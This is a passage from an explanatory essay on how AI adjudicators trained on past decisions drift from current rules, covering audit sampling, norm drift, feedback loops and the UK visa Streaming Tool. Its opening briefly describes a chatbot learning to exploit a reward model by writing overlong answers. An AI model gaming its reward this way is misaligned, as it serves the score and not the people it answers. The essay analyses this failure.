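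For example, if the archived answers about compost run from 50 to 200 words and people tended to prefer the longer ones because they were more complete, the reward model learns that longer is better. Nothing in the archive shows that people would dislike a 2,000-word answer, so the chatbot may learn to write answers that long.

A held-out test can miss this because its comparisons also contain only the earlier models' answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends monitoring how far the chatbot has moved from the model it started as, and looking at answers with extreme scores. These checks can show developers that something is wrong, but developers still need people's opinions of the new answers. Similarly, according to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), a fixed reward model does worse on people whose preferences differ from those in the archive,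 and recovers only after more training on new preference data, which is slow and costly.

Testing on a different archive is harder than a held-out test, but the results are difficult to interpret. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models across several preference datasets, which differed in the length of the answers, their source and how people or models had judged them. Because all of these changed together, the results don't show which one made the reward models perform worse.

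### Searching the discarded pile

A moderator can still read a post that nobody reported, and people can still compare a chatbot's new answers, whereas a court can't find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The main way to repair moderation and chatbot archives is therefore an audit sample, a set of cases picked at random for people to decide independently, regardless of the model's output.

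Lawyers have used audit samples for years. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails and other files for those relevant to the case. EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019) describes how a model can help:

1. Lawyers read some of the documents and code each one as relevant or not.
2. A model learns from their codes and ranks the remaining documents.
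3. The team chooses a cut-off. People can check the documents above it before handing them over, but usually nobody reads the ones below.
4. To find out what they missed, reviewers may read a random sample of the documents below the cut-off.

The last step is an elusion test, since it looks for relevant documents that eluded the search. Suppose a company has a million documents. Its lawyers read the top 100,000 and find 7,200 relevant ones. They then sample 3,000 of the other 900,000 and find 6 more:

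6 / 3,000 = 0.2%

0.2% × 900,000 = 1,800 missed documents

A count as small as 6 could have been quite different by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07% to 0.43%, or about 660 to 3,900 missed documents.

Because relevant documents were rare to begin with, a rate of 0.2% can still mean that the lawyers missed a large share of them. They found 7,200 of an estimated 9,000, so their recall was 80%, with a range of 65% to 92% based on the interval for the missed documents. If they had found only 1,800 relevant documents above the cut-off, the same 0.2% would mean that they had missed half.

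*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points. For a collection of 900,000 documents, that margin is 18,000 documents, ten times the number this company is estimated to have missed. The actual margin is narrower when relevant documents are rare, so it is better to calculate the interval from the number of relevant documents found in the sample.

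Even a sample with no relevant documents doesn't prove that the pile has none. If a sample of 3,000 contains none, the rate could still be about 0.1%, or 900 missed documents. Such a sample is even weaker evidence if the team keeps sampling until it gets one. When 0.1% of a pile is relevant, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no relevant documents. After five such samples, the chance that at least one contained none is 90%, even if the search never improved. In *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) found that most rules for stopping a common type of review lack valid statistical guarantees, and developed rules that have them.

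Elusion tests also miss mistakes above the cut-off. If the company's lawyers wrongly coded 1,800 relevant documents as irrelevant while reading the top 100,000, recall falls from 80% to 67%, but a sample from the discarded pile cannot show the drop. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall for this reason. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (2024) found that one provider's elusion test gave inconsistent and improbably high estimates.

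Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, recommend sampling from every group of documents: those that reviewers coded as relevant, those they coded as irrelevant, those the model excluded and those an earlier keyword search excluded. Independent reviewers then decide whether each sampled document is relevant. This check is limited because two equally competent teams agree on no more than about 70% of the documents that either one calls relevant, so a measured recall of 70% can reflect good work.

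The gardening forum could do something similar every month. Moderators would read a random sample of the posts the model removed and another of the posts it left up, without seeing the model's scores. If only 1% of the posts left up break a rule, a sample of 300 will contain about three violations, too few to learn much from. So the forum might read one in ten of the higher-scoring posts and one in a thousand of the rest, then count each violation as 10 or 1,000 when estimating the total. The verdicts would also give the next model some examples of posts that nobody reported. The selection within each group has to be random, though, because if the model chose the posts, the verdicts would again come from an unrepresentative set of cases.

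### What Canada's checks can find

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) uses tools that can approve an applicant's eligibility but never refuse it. Two of these tools handle work permit applications from people already in Canada, using rules that staff wrote without machine learning. According to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the department monitors whether officers make the same positive findings of eligibility as these two tools.

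This check should reveal whether a tool approves people whom officers would find ineligible, provided the officers don't know what the tool decided. But it covers only approvals, so it misses applicants whom the tool could have approved but sent for a full review. Suppose a tool approves 600 of 1,000 routine applications from one country and 300 of 1,000 equally routine applications from another. If officers agree with all 900 approvals, the tool gets a perfect score, even though 700 people from the second country have to wait for a full review, compared with 400 from the first.

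IRCC says the check ensures the tools haven't introduced bias, and it rates their effect on equality as little or none because they can't refuse anyone. Agreement on approvals isn't enough to support that. Officers already decide every file the tools pass to them, so the department could learn more by counting how many of these files turned out to be routine and comparing the numbers by country.

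Agreement with officers also can't reveal a prejudice they share, just as agreement with the selection panel couldn't at St George's. This is a bigger concern for the department's four tools whose rules were learned from past decisions. And a refused applicant, like a jailed defendant, never gets the chance to show that the decision was unnecessary.

The Canadian government also requires a peer review for systems at this level of impact. Its Open Government Portal tags several of the department's assessments with "peer review", including those for overseas visitor visas and visitor records. A reviewer might notice a bad rule or a missing safeguard. But the department can choose a reviewer from another public body or a contractor, and it can publish a plain-language summary instead of the full review. Examining the design can't show how often a tool is wrong. Officers would have to decide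 a random sample of files from both piles, without seeing the tool's result, to measure that.

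## When rules and language change after the archive closes

A random sample of cases that officers or moderators decide without seeing the model's result shows how often the model was wrong at the time, but not how it will do once the rules change.

In June, the gardening forum voted to strike "including joking ones" from rule 4. Suppose moderators had removed 900 joking threats before the vote, and the classifier learned to remove them too. The vote doesn't change the classifier's weights, so it keeps removing jokes. Retraining helps only slowly. If moderators approve 100 such jokes a month and the forum retrains on its whole archive, the removal probability after one month is 900 in 1,000, or 0.9. Approvals catch up with removals after nine months. Until then, a classifier that removes posts above 0.5 enforces the repealed wording. The delay is longer if the classifier deletes the jokes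 before moderators can approve them.

The right decision can also change while the rule stays the same, because words acquire new meanings. Suppose members start using "slug" for anyone who skips a turn on the watering rota. "Another slug on plot 12", which reported a pest in 2024, is then an insult in 2026. People's tolerance can change too. After a nasty quarrel, members may stop finding threats about compost heaps funny. Rule changes, new meanings and changes in tolerance are all norm drift, since the same text now deserves a different verdict. A model can read the date and wording of a vote to change a rule, but a change in tolerance may leave no trace except in new decisions.

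### A new rule and old verdicts

On 7 January 2025 Meta rewrote its hate speech rules and renamed them "hateful conduct" rules. According to Schneider's *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (2025), the new version allows much more, including allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta still bans Blackface, Holocaust denial and some slurs. The digital rights group EFF adds that the rules still prohibit calling people mentally ill because of other protected characteristics. But Meta now allows users to argue for excluding people from the military, policing or teaching because of their gender or sexual orientation, and it deleted its ban on comparing protected groups to filth.

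Which of Meta's old labels would still be valid? The table gives an inference from these reports, not Meta's own account.

| Old label | Status after the revision |
|---|---|
| Left up | Valid |
| Removed for Holocaust denial | Valid |
| Removed for calling a religious group mentally ill | Valid |
| Removed for calling gay people mentally ill | False |
| Removed for arguing that women should not serve in the army | False |
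| Removed for comparing a protected group to filth | Unclear |

If a revision only loosens a rule, anything that passed the old version also passes the new one, so past approvals remain valid and only the removals need rechecking. If it only tightens the rule, the removals remain valid and the approvals need rechecking.

The last row is unclear because the public text is only a summary. The Independent notes that Meta's moderators apply far more detailed rules, which the company usually keeps secret. It also notes that one comparison Meta had deleted from the public text reappeared under another bullet point. The deletion of a ban from the public text therefore doesn't prove that Meta now permits what it banned.

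Sorting the removals also requires knowing why each post was removed. If the archive gives only "hate speech" as the reason, someone has to read the posts again. Even a more specific reason may not be enough, because a moderator who found one violation had no need to look for another. For example, a post removed for calling gay people mentally ill should still come down if it also used a banned slur.

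*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version arranges the guidance under five values, including honesty and harm minimisation, and drops much of the detailed guidance on style.

Preference labels made under the old version would be harder to sort than Meta's removals, though this too is an inference. Suppose one labeller preferred answer A because answer B invented a source. That label is still valid, since honesty is among the five values. Another labeller preferred A because it followed a formatting guideline that OpenAI has since dropped. That label accurately records what the labeller preferred, but the preference no longer matters. Both rows show only that A won, so a reward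 model trained on them would keep rewarding the old format as well as honesty.

### New words or new topics?

In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) measured how well classifiers perform on posts written after their training period. They used five collections of social media posts that people had labelled as abusive or not, and split each one in two ways. One split mixed the dates, so the training and test posts came from the same months. The other used the earliest 70% of posts for training and the latest 15% for testing. The table gives results for fine-tuned language models.

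| Posts | Period | F1, dates mixed | F1, later posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Italian, hatred of immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 26 months | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| English, abuse and hate | 10 days | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Time alone can't explain the losses, since testing on later posts made almost no difference in a Chinese collection spanning eight years. The largest loss had a lot to do with hostile tweets about contestants on an Australian cooking show, *My Kitchen Rules*, which filled the later months of the first collection. A classifier that had already trained on other hate speech found 84% of the abusive tweets when the training and test sets mixed tweets from all dates, but only 40% when it was tested on later tweets. The labellers knew the show and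 recognised attacks on the contestants as sexist, but the contestants' names weren't in the classifier's training data. The Chinese collection came from searches for general terms such as "feminism", so it depended less on particular events.

Jin and colleagues also tested a general language model that they hadn't trained on any of these tweets. It scored 0.71 on the later English tweets and 0.64 on the mixed sample, so the later tweets weren't simply harder to judge. The model may have done better on them because they contained more swearing.

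This is mostly case drift, and the test could hardly have found anything else, because each collection came from a single labelling project whose labellers presumably applied the same standard to early and late posts. Such a test can show that a classifier fails on subjects missing from its training data, such as a new cooking show, but not that it applies a repealed rule. To find norm drift, someone has to judge the same posts again at a later date.

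There is also some evidence about changes in meaning. Jin and colleagues describe a 2022 study by McGillivray and others, who listed words that had gained or lost an offensive sense between 2019 and 2020. Using the list improved detection even when the training set was small and older. A forum could keep a similar list of new insults if someone notices them.

### People who change their minds

A reviewer's standard can shift during a single grading session. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024), a study of developers grading language model outputs, calls this criteria drift. It happens because people work out their grading criteria partly by grading. Suppose a developer passes thirty answers about compost, then reads one that recommends adding used cat litter and decides that answers must take account of hygiene. Some of the first thirty would now fail, but the archive still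 lists them as passes. The developer could fix this by grading the early answers again at the end.

It is harder to tell whether someone has changed their mind or made a mistake when their answers are days or weeks apart. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Participants completed up to five sessions over as long as two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions changed their answer to the same pair 6–20% of the time on average. They changed more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Models trained on participants whose answers were least stable made more errors, and those errors increased over time.

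Some participants took fewer factors into account as the sessions went on. A participant who stops penalising patients for heavy drinking may have thought about fairness, or may be tired of reading eight facts about each patient. A developer should follow the change only if it came from thinking about fairness, but the choices look the same either way.

Repeating pairs within a session helps a little in distinguishing noise from real change. If people contradict themselves as often within one sitting as across two weeks, the changes are probably noise. Keswani and colleagues found that models fitted to a person's separate sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart. This suggests noise isn't the whole explanation, though growing boredom could have the same effect.

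A society's moral values can change over centuries. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProgressGym* that RLHF copies the moral blind spots of the people who supply the preferences. By that argument, a chatbot trained on the preferences of a society that accepted slavery would have accepted it too. They trained 18 language models on texts from 1221 to 2022, two for each century, as stand-ins for the people of the time. They then tested whether training methods could keep up with changing values, predict later ones, and avoid holding back change in the stand-ins' values when the AI's answers influence them.

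One method realigned the AI to each century's preferences in turn, while others also projected the trend forwards. Neither approach was consistently better. On the test of keeping up with changing values, the best projection method scored 6.75 with RLHF, against 4.28 for realignment, but realignment scored slightly higher with a different training technique. The researchers call these results exploratory and admit that their stand-ins for historical values reflect those values only to a limited extent. The prediction test also scores methods by how close they come to later values, so any later change counts as progress. An adjudicator shouldn't apply predicted values in any case, because people can only follow the rules they have now.

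Value lock-in is the possibility that AI trained on current values will slow or prevent later change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated people who each have a personal AI assistant. The assistant keeps a picture of its user's values and pulls the user towards it, while experience pulls the user towards values that suit present conditions. When conditions change at a steady rate, the user ends up with values that suited conditions some time ago. The lag, in time steps, is

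lag = (1 + α/λ) / w

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture, and w is how fast the user learns from experience. With w at 0.05, the formula gives these lags:

| Pull (α) | Updating speed (λ) | Lag in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |

In the simulation, each assistant pulls its user towards the past. A pull five times as strong does no extra harm if the assistant also updates five times as fast. After a large, sudden shock, a simulated population with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with a pull of 0.5 stayed stuck. People in the stuck population kept using their assistants because the assistants still agreed with them. This result follows partly from the simulation's assumptions, which include the pull itself and a single best set of values at any moment. The formula is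 more useful for showing how much it can help to update the assistant faster.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when many people share one AI. The AI learns its views from its users, and each user then treats those views as independent evidence, which counts the user's own opinion twice. In the paper's mathematical model, 100 users and one AI settle on a false belief if each side gives the other's opinion more than a tenth of the weight it gives its own. The evidence from actual use is weaker. The variety of concepts in people's messages to GPT models fell and stayed lower after some new versions came out, but in other cases it rose. New versions may also have attracted different users or tasks.

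### Do courts freeze the past too?

Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, argues that turning law into software freezes the future and scales the past. She is mainly concerned with rules written directly into code, such as a fraud system that stops someone's benefits when a risk score passes a set threshold. A program needs exact conditions, so somebody has to settle what a rule means before the cases arrive. Written law deliberately uses open terms such as "good faith" and "reasonable" so that courts can deal with unforeseen circumstances, while a programmer can only add rules for circumstances that someone has anticipated.

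Hildebrandt sets data-driven law aside in this chapter, but part of the argument covers trained models. No one can train a model on future data, and people change their behaviour in response to predictions. Once the gardening forum's members notice that posts mentioning the "compost heap" get removed, they will word their threats differently, for example by mentioning the "wood chipper" instead.

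The need for stable law justifies a trained adjudicator only while its standard matches the published rule. Hildebrandt accepts that law needs enough consistency for people to foresee the consequences of their actions, and judges who follow precedent also carry past decisions forward. But a member who reads rule 4 in July and makes a joke that it allows couldn't have predicted that a classifier consistently applying an older standard would remove the post.

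The comparison with precedent also fails because courts and classifiers change course differently. A court can distinguish an old case by identifying a relevant difference between it and the new one, or, if it has enough authority, overrule the old case. It normally gives reasons, which lawyers can attack in the next case. Lower courts then follow a single new ruling even if 900 earlier decisions went the other way. In a classifier's training data, that ruling is only one row alongside the 900 earlier ones.

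A bad precedent can last for decades before a suitable case reaches a court that can overrule it, while an engineer can retrain a classifier overnight. But a person who loses under an old precedent can at least ask a court to reconsider it, whereas a user whose post is removed can get the classifier changed only if the organisation has created a way to do so.

Some automated systems work more like a court. The procedure that Chen and Zhang tested retrieves past cases and bases the verdict on those that a reviewer accepts as precedents. With this procedure, the forum could mark its 900 removals as overruled, and the next joke would stay up. Language models also weaken Hildebrandt's point about exact conditions, because they can apply a word like "reasonable" without anyone defining it first.

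### Models that read the current rule

Platforms have long struggled to keep classifiers up to date. Iyer's *Transcript* (2024) reproduces a talk in which Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's first content rules, describes the delay. After a policy changes, moderators have to learn the new version and then label thousands or tens of thousands of examples before engineers can retrain the model. The moderators are also slow to adapt because they work from an approximate memory of the rules.

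OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard avoids this wait. A developer gives the model a written policy and a post, and the model reasons about whether the post breaks the policy. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* says a changed rule can take effect in hours instead of weeks.

OpenAI tested the model on several policies at once and counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference labels under every policy. By that measure, the larger version was 46.3% accurate and GPT-5 was 43.2% accurate, according to Maginative. Accuracy on a single policy would be higher, since a model that is right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies gets all seven right only 48% of the time. The figures don't show how the model compares with a trained classifier.

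TechInformed reports that OpenAI warns that classifiers trained on large labelled collections can still do better than its model on some complex risks. OpenAI recommends the model when small classifiers handle a nuanced subject badly, when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier, or when explaining a label matters more than speed.

In the fantasy football subreddit, a model trained on past removals did far better than an older chatbot given the subreddit's rules. But the test used past removals as the right answers, which favours the model that learned from them. Lu and colleagues' fine-tuned model became much less accurate once the policy changed. A trained classifier may therefore go from the better choice to the worse one when the rules change.

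Reddit's Rules Hub works on the same principle as OpenAI's model. Its language models judge whether a post violates the intent of a subreddit's rule (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). Moderators write the rules and choose whether the system reports or removes suspected violations. They can also try a rule on older posts before switching it on, so the gardening forum could see how many jokes its June vote would restore. Reddit tested the tool with moderators from more than 700 communities, but says it isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated ones. Horne gives no accuracy figures.

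Suppose the forum adopts such a model and gives it the amended rule 4. The model will probably allow the jokes at once, but several other things stay as they were:

- **The vocabulary.** The model learned its language before "slug" became an insult on this forum. Somebody has to add the new meaning to the policy.
- **The reading of open terms.** Rule 4 still forbids "threats", and the model's sense of where a joke ends and a threat begins comes from its training.
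- **Unwritten tolerance.** If members have grown tired of violent jokes but haven't voted on them, there is no new text for the model to read.
- **The first filter.** To save money, the forum might let its old classifier choose which posts the new model reads. The old standard then still determines which violations the new model has a chance to catch.
- **The test.** If the held-out labels date from before June, every joke that the new model rightly allows counts as an error. The forum could conclude that the old classifier is more accurate and switch back to it.

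### Dates, weights and fresh verdicts

To prevent that last mistake, the forum has to update its labels as well as its policy. The simplest method is to give old labels less weight in training. For example, a label could lose half its weight every year:

weight = 0.5^(age in years)

A three-year-old label would then count for an eighth as much as a new one. If the 900 removed jokes were all a year old at the time of the vote, new approvals would outweigh them after about four months instead of nine. Some evidence suggests that recent labels are more useful. Jin and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Florio and others of Italian posts about immigrants. It found that training data from close to the test period greatly improved results, whereas simply adding more data did not.

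But a label's age is a poor guide to its validity when a rule changes suddenly. After Meta's revision, a 2021 removal for Holocaust denial is still valid, while a December 2024 removal for calling gay people mentally ill is not. Down-weighting by age would give more weight to the wrong one. It would also reduce the weight of the few examples of rare violations, such as a scam that has appeared on the forum twice in five years. Each label therefore needs a date, the version of the rule, and the clause that the moderator applied.

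Relabelling deals with a sudden change more precisely, and it need not mean reading the whole archive again:

1. A policy-reading model judges every old post under both the old wording and the new.
2. Moderators decide the posts on which its two verdicts differ.
3. They also decide a random sample of the remaining posts, to find out what the model missed.

In the archive that Lu and colleagues used, the revision changed 10,000 of 50,000 labels. If the model flagged exactly those posts and moderators spent 30 seconds on each, the review would take about 83 hours. In practice, the model would miss some and flag others unnecessarily. Moderators also can't recover context that was never in the archive, such as the request to stop.

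When moderators become more or less tolerant without a rule change, the model has no new wording to compare with the old. The forum could instead have moderators rejudge the same 500 old posts every year, and judge some of them twice within a week to measure noise. If 8% of verdicts change within a week and 20% after a year, much of the difference is probably drift. Recording who gave each verdict would help show whether the same moderators had changed their minds or new ones had brought a different standard.

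A stricter option is to give labels an expiry date, after which nobody may use them for training until a moderator has confirmed them. Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann (2026), in *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice*, propose something similar for criminal records, which institutions could keep while giving older ones less weight and limiting how long they can be used in particular decisions. Their reason is that people change, which doesn't apply to the text of an old post but does apply if the forum's model counts a member's past removals as a sign of future trouble. Without an expiry date, a member who lost several posts under the old rule 4 would still carry a penalty for jokes that anyone may now make.

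Expiring every label after the same period would discard too much. The forum could keep labels on fake seed advertisements for a long time, since their status is unlikely to change, and labels on insults for a shorter time, since the meaning of insults shifts. Labels on joking threats should expire on the day the members amend rule 4.

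## When the adjudicator's decisions become the next archive

When a label expires, a moderator has to confirm it. Suppose the gardening forum speeds this up by showing the classifier's verdict beside each old post, with a button marked "Agree". A moderator clicks through two hundred posts in an evening, and the software stores the results as new human decisions. Some are the moderator's own judgements, but others are the classifier's verdicts recorded under the moderator's name. The next classifier will train on both.

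The same can happen with new cases wherever a model makes a suggestion before a person decides. When an officer accepts a suggested refusal or an arbitrator signs an award that began as an AI draft, the decision joins the archive. If the next model trains on these records, it learns partly from its predecessor. Whether the predecessor's errors persist depends largely on how often reviewers follow its suggestions.

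### The loop in numbers

A hypothetical council uses a model to help decide who gets an allotment. The model was trained on the council's archive from years when officers often refused people who rented their homes, expecting them to move away, so it suggests refusing 30% of renters. The council has since dropped that policy, and officers working without the model would refuse only 10%. If they follow the model in 80% of cases and apply the current standard in the rest, the council records a refusal rate for renters of 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%.

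The next model trains on those decisions and suggests refusing 26%. In general,

r(next) = a × r + (1 − a) × q

Here r is the model's suggested refusal rate, q is the rate under the current standard, and a is the share of cases in which officers follow the model. The table shows the recorded refusal rate after repeated retraining if each model trains only on the latest round of decisions.

| Share followed (a) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
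|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 15% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 22.8% | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 29% | 28.1% | 27.1% | 22.0% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

When a is 0.8, the excess over 10% halves in just over three rounds. When a is 0.95, it takes between thirteen and fourteen rounds to halve, which is more than a decade if the council retrains once a year. When a is 1, the old policy's effect persists indefinitely, even though an officer signs every decision.

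Comparing the model's suggestions with the archive wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model appears more accurate the more officers defer to it. If they follow it in 95% of cases, its suggestions match at least 95% of the recorded decisions.

So far, each model has copied its archive's refusal rate exactly. Now let each round of training add a small error, b, so that the model suggests refusing slightly more tenants than the archive did. With r as the recorded rate, the equation becomes

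r(next) = a × (r + b) + (1 − a) × q

The recorded rate stops changing when r(next) equals r, which gives

r = q + a × b / (1 − a)

If b is one percentage point and a is 0.8, the refusal rate settles 4 points too high, at 14%. If a is 0.95, it settles 19 points too high, at 29%. The final rate doesn't depend on the first archive, so with a at 0.95, even a council that began with fair records would slowly come to refuse nearly three times as many tenants as it should.

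The equation assumes that officers are equally likely to follow good and bad suggestions. If they mostly overrule bad ones, errors fade faster. The equation also assumes that officers' own standard stays at 10%. If officers see daily recommendations to refuse tenants, they might come to judge tenants the same way, and then even their independent decisions would carry the error forward.

### When retraining settles down

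*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use gives the same model.

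They proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model changes by a given amount. γ measures how sharply the training loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so if that ratio is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero.

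In the allotment example without the added error, the model can be a single number, the refusal rate. If training minimises squared error, then γ = β and ε = a, so the condition becomes a < 1, which agrees with the table.

When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, an event happens only when the model predicts that it won't, so the prediction flips every round. Something similar could happen on the gardening forum. The model predicts a wave of fake seed advertisements, so moderators watch for them and the sellers leave. The next model, trained on this quiet period, predicts none, so moderators relax and the sellers return. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a method that prevents large changes from one model to the next and reports that researchers have extended the convergence results to neural networks.

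Retraining can converge on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which it settles on the worst available model, the one with the highest average loss on the data it brings about. Perdomo and colleagues show that under stronger conditions a stable model must be close to the best one, though "best" here means fitting the data that result from the model's own use. If officers followed every suggestion, a model that refused 30% of tenants would fit those data perfectly.

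### How feedback amplifies a bias

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a simpler loop that is closer to an archive of decisions. In each round, people label m new examples, the current model labels k more, and the next model trains on everything collected so far. Suppose that training never adds more than δ to the bias already in the data. They proved that the model's bias, measured against the original human labels, then never exceeds

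(m + k) / m × δ

With 80 model labels for every 20 human ones, the multiplier is 5. It is also 5 in the allotment example. When a is 0.8 and b is one point, the recorded rate settles 4 points too high and the model's suggestions settle 5 points too high.

One test of this used photographs of people doing various activities. In the activities examined, women made up 60% to 80% of the people labelled, and about 70% overall. The first model labelled 90% of the people as female. After 16 rounds, that share was 97% when models supplied 80% of the new labels, and 95% when they supplied half. The extra human labels helped little because the first model already exaggerated the imbalance by 20 points. Even a multiplier of 2 allows an error of 40 points, which is more than the 30 points between 70% and 100%.

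The loop increased bias much less when the first model's error was small. In a collection of images where half showed dogs, 90 rounds raised the share that the model labelled as dogs by 0.8 percentage points when models supplied 80% of the labels, and by 0.3 points when they supplied half. The models' overall accuracy improved over the same period because they had more data, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

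How a model handles uncertain cases strongly affects the next archive. Suppose a set of photographs shows healthcare workers, two-thirds nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always chooses the likelier label calls all of them nurses, so the next archive has no one labeled a doctor. A model that picks labels at random in proportion to their probability keeps the ratio at two to one. Taori and Hashimoto found that models behaving more like the second kind were more stable.

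An automated adjudicator with a threshold behaves like the first kind. If moderators wrongly removed 60% of the forum's near-identical jokes, it can remove all of them, and the next archive then records the higher rate. Deciding each joke by lottery would keep the rate steady but would be unfair. The forum could instead store the probability of 0.6 beside the verdict and train the next model on that probability. This would keep the loop from making the moderators' error worse, but it wouldn't correct the error.

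### Visa refusals as evidence of risk

In 2015, the UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, introduced its Streaming Tool for visa applications, which critics said contained such a loop. A 2017 report by the immigration inspectorate, *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, describes a series of yes-or-no questions that led to a rating of Green, Amber or Red. An officer then decided whether to issue the visa. The Home Office supplied the tool with data on known immigration abuses and regularly updated it using intelligence and feedback from officers.

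Nationality was one of the factors. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), the loop worked like this:

1. The Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities. A nationality could join the list because of a high number of "adverse events", such as people overstaying their visas.
2. The tool automatically rated applicants of those nationalities Red.
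3. Officers examined Red applications more closely and refused more of them.
4. Each refusal counted as another adverse event, which helped to keep the nationality on the list.

The inspectors obtained figures for visit visas that the Croydon office decided in January and February 2017. The last column gives the number of decisions the office expected an officer to make each day.

| Rating | Applications | Issued | Refused | Daily target |
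|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.36% | 3.64% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.08% | 18.92% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.59% | 51.41% | 25 |

The claimants who later challenged the tool treated the gap in visa approval rates between Green and Red applicants as evidence that the ratings swayed officers. The gap alone is weak evidence, because a tool that accurately identified doubtful applications would also produce one. Officers also issued visas to nearly half of the Red applicants, so they did not automatically follow the ratings.

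The office's procedures suggest some pressure on officers to agree with the tool's rating. Managers didn't have to review decisions that matched the rating, except in general quality checks, but an officer who approved a Red application had to justify it to someone more senior. When inspectors disputed certain decisions, managers appeared to defend them by pointing to the rating. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) cites the 2017 report's concern that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool".

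Even officers who ignored the colours could have kept the feedback loop going. In a working day of seven and a half hours, the targets allowed about 6 minutes for a Green application and 18 for a Red one. Two countries might each have 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom have a serious flaw in their papers. If a 6-minute check finds 40 of the flaws and an 18-minute check finds 90, the country rated Green has a refusal rate of 4% and the country rated Red has a rate of 9%. The difference comes from the length of the checks, but it would seem to justify checking Red applications for longer.

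The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court in 2020 with the support of Foxglove, a group that campaigns on the use of technology. According to *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), a notice from the charity's barristers at Monckton Chambers, the charity argued that using nationality was unlawful racial discrimination, that the feedback loop made the tool irrational, and that the ratings encouraged confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

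The government suspended the tool from 7 August 2020, before any hearing. In a letter quoted in Trendall (2020), *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*, the government's lawyers promised a redesign that would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality, but said this did not mean the home secretary accepted the allegations. According to EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications*, the charity's legal policy director said the decision "effectively concedes the claim". But no court ruled on whether the tool was lawful or whether the loop worked as the charity alleged. The Home Office also didn't reveal how much weight the tool gave to each factor, so outsiders can't calculate how strong the loop was.

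*Visas* (Malhotra, 2024), a ministerial written answer to Parliament, said that the system "did not use Artificial Intelligence". That may well be true, but the loop didn't require AI. The learning happened within the institution, as officers refused applications, officials counted the refusals when they assessed nationalities, and the tool applied the resulting list to new applicants. Machine learning could automate those steps, but a ministry can create the same loop with a spreadsheet and a yearly meeting.

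The first replacement ignored nationality. Staff checked four facts about each applicant, including recent travel and whether the trip would cost more than a tenth of the applicant's annual income. Neal reports that in October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities whose applications needed closer examination. Responding to Neal's inspection, the Home Office welcomed the finding that it had "designed out" the old tool's ethical problems. Whether it also removed the loop depends on whether refusals can still help put a nationality on the new list.

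### How closely reviewers follow suggestions

The share of suggestions that reviewers follow, a, determines how dangerous a loop is, and experiments give very different impressions of it. *The LLM Effect* (2024) asked expert annotators to assign topics to transcripts. Their labels agreed with a language model's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% of the time when they saw its suggestions. If they adopted the suggestion in a share a of cases and otherwise worked as before, then

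0.439 + a × (1 − 0.439) = 0.715

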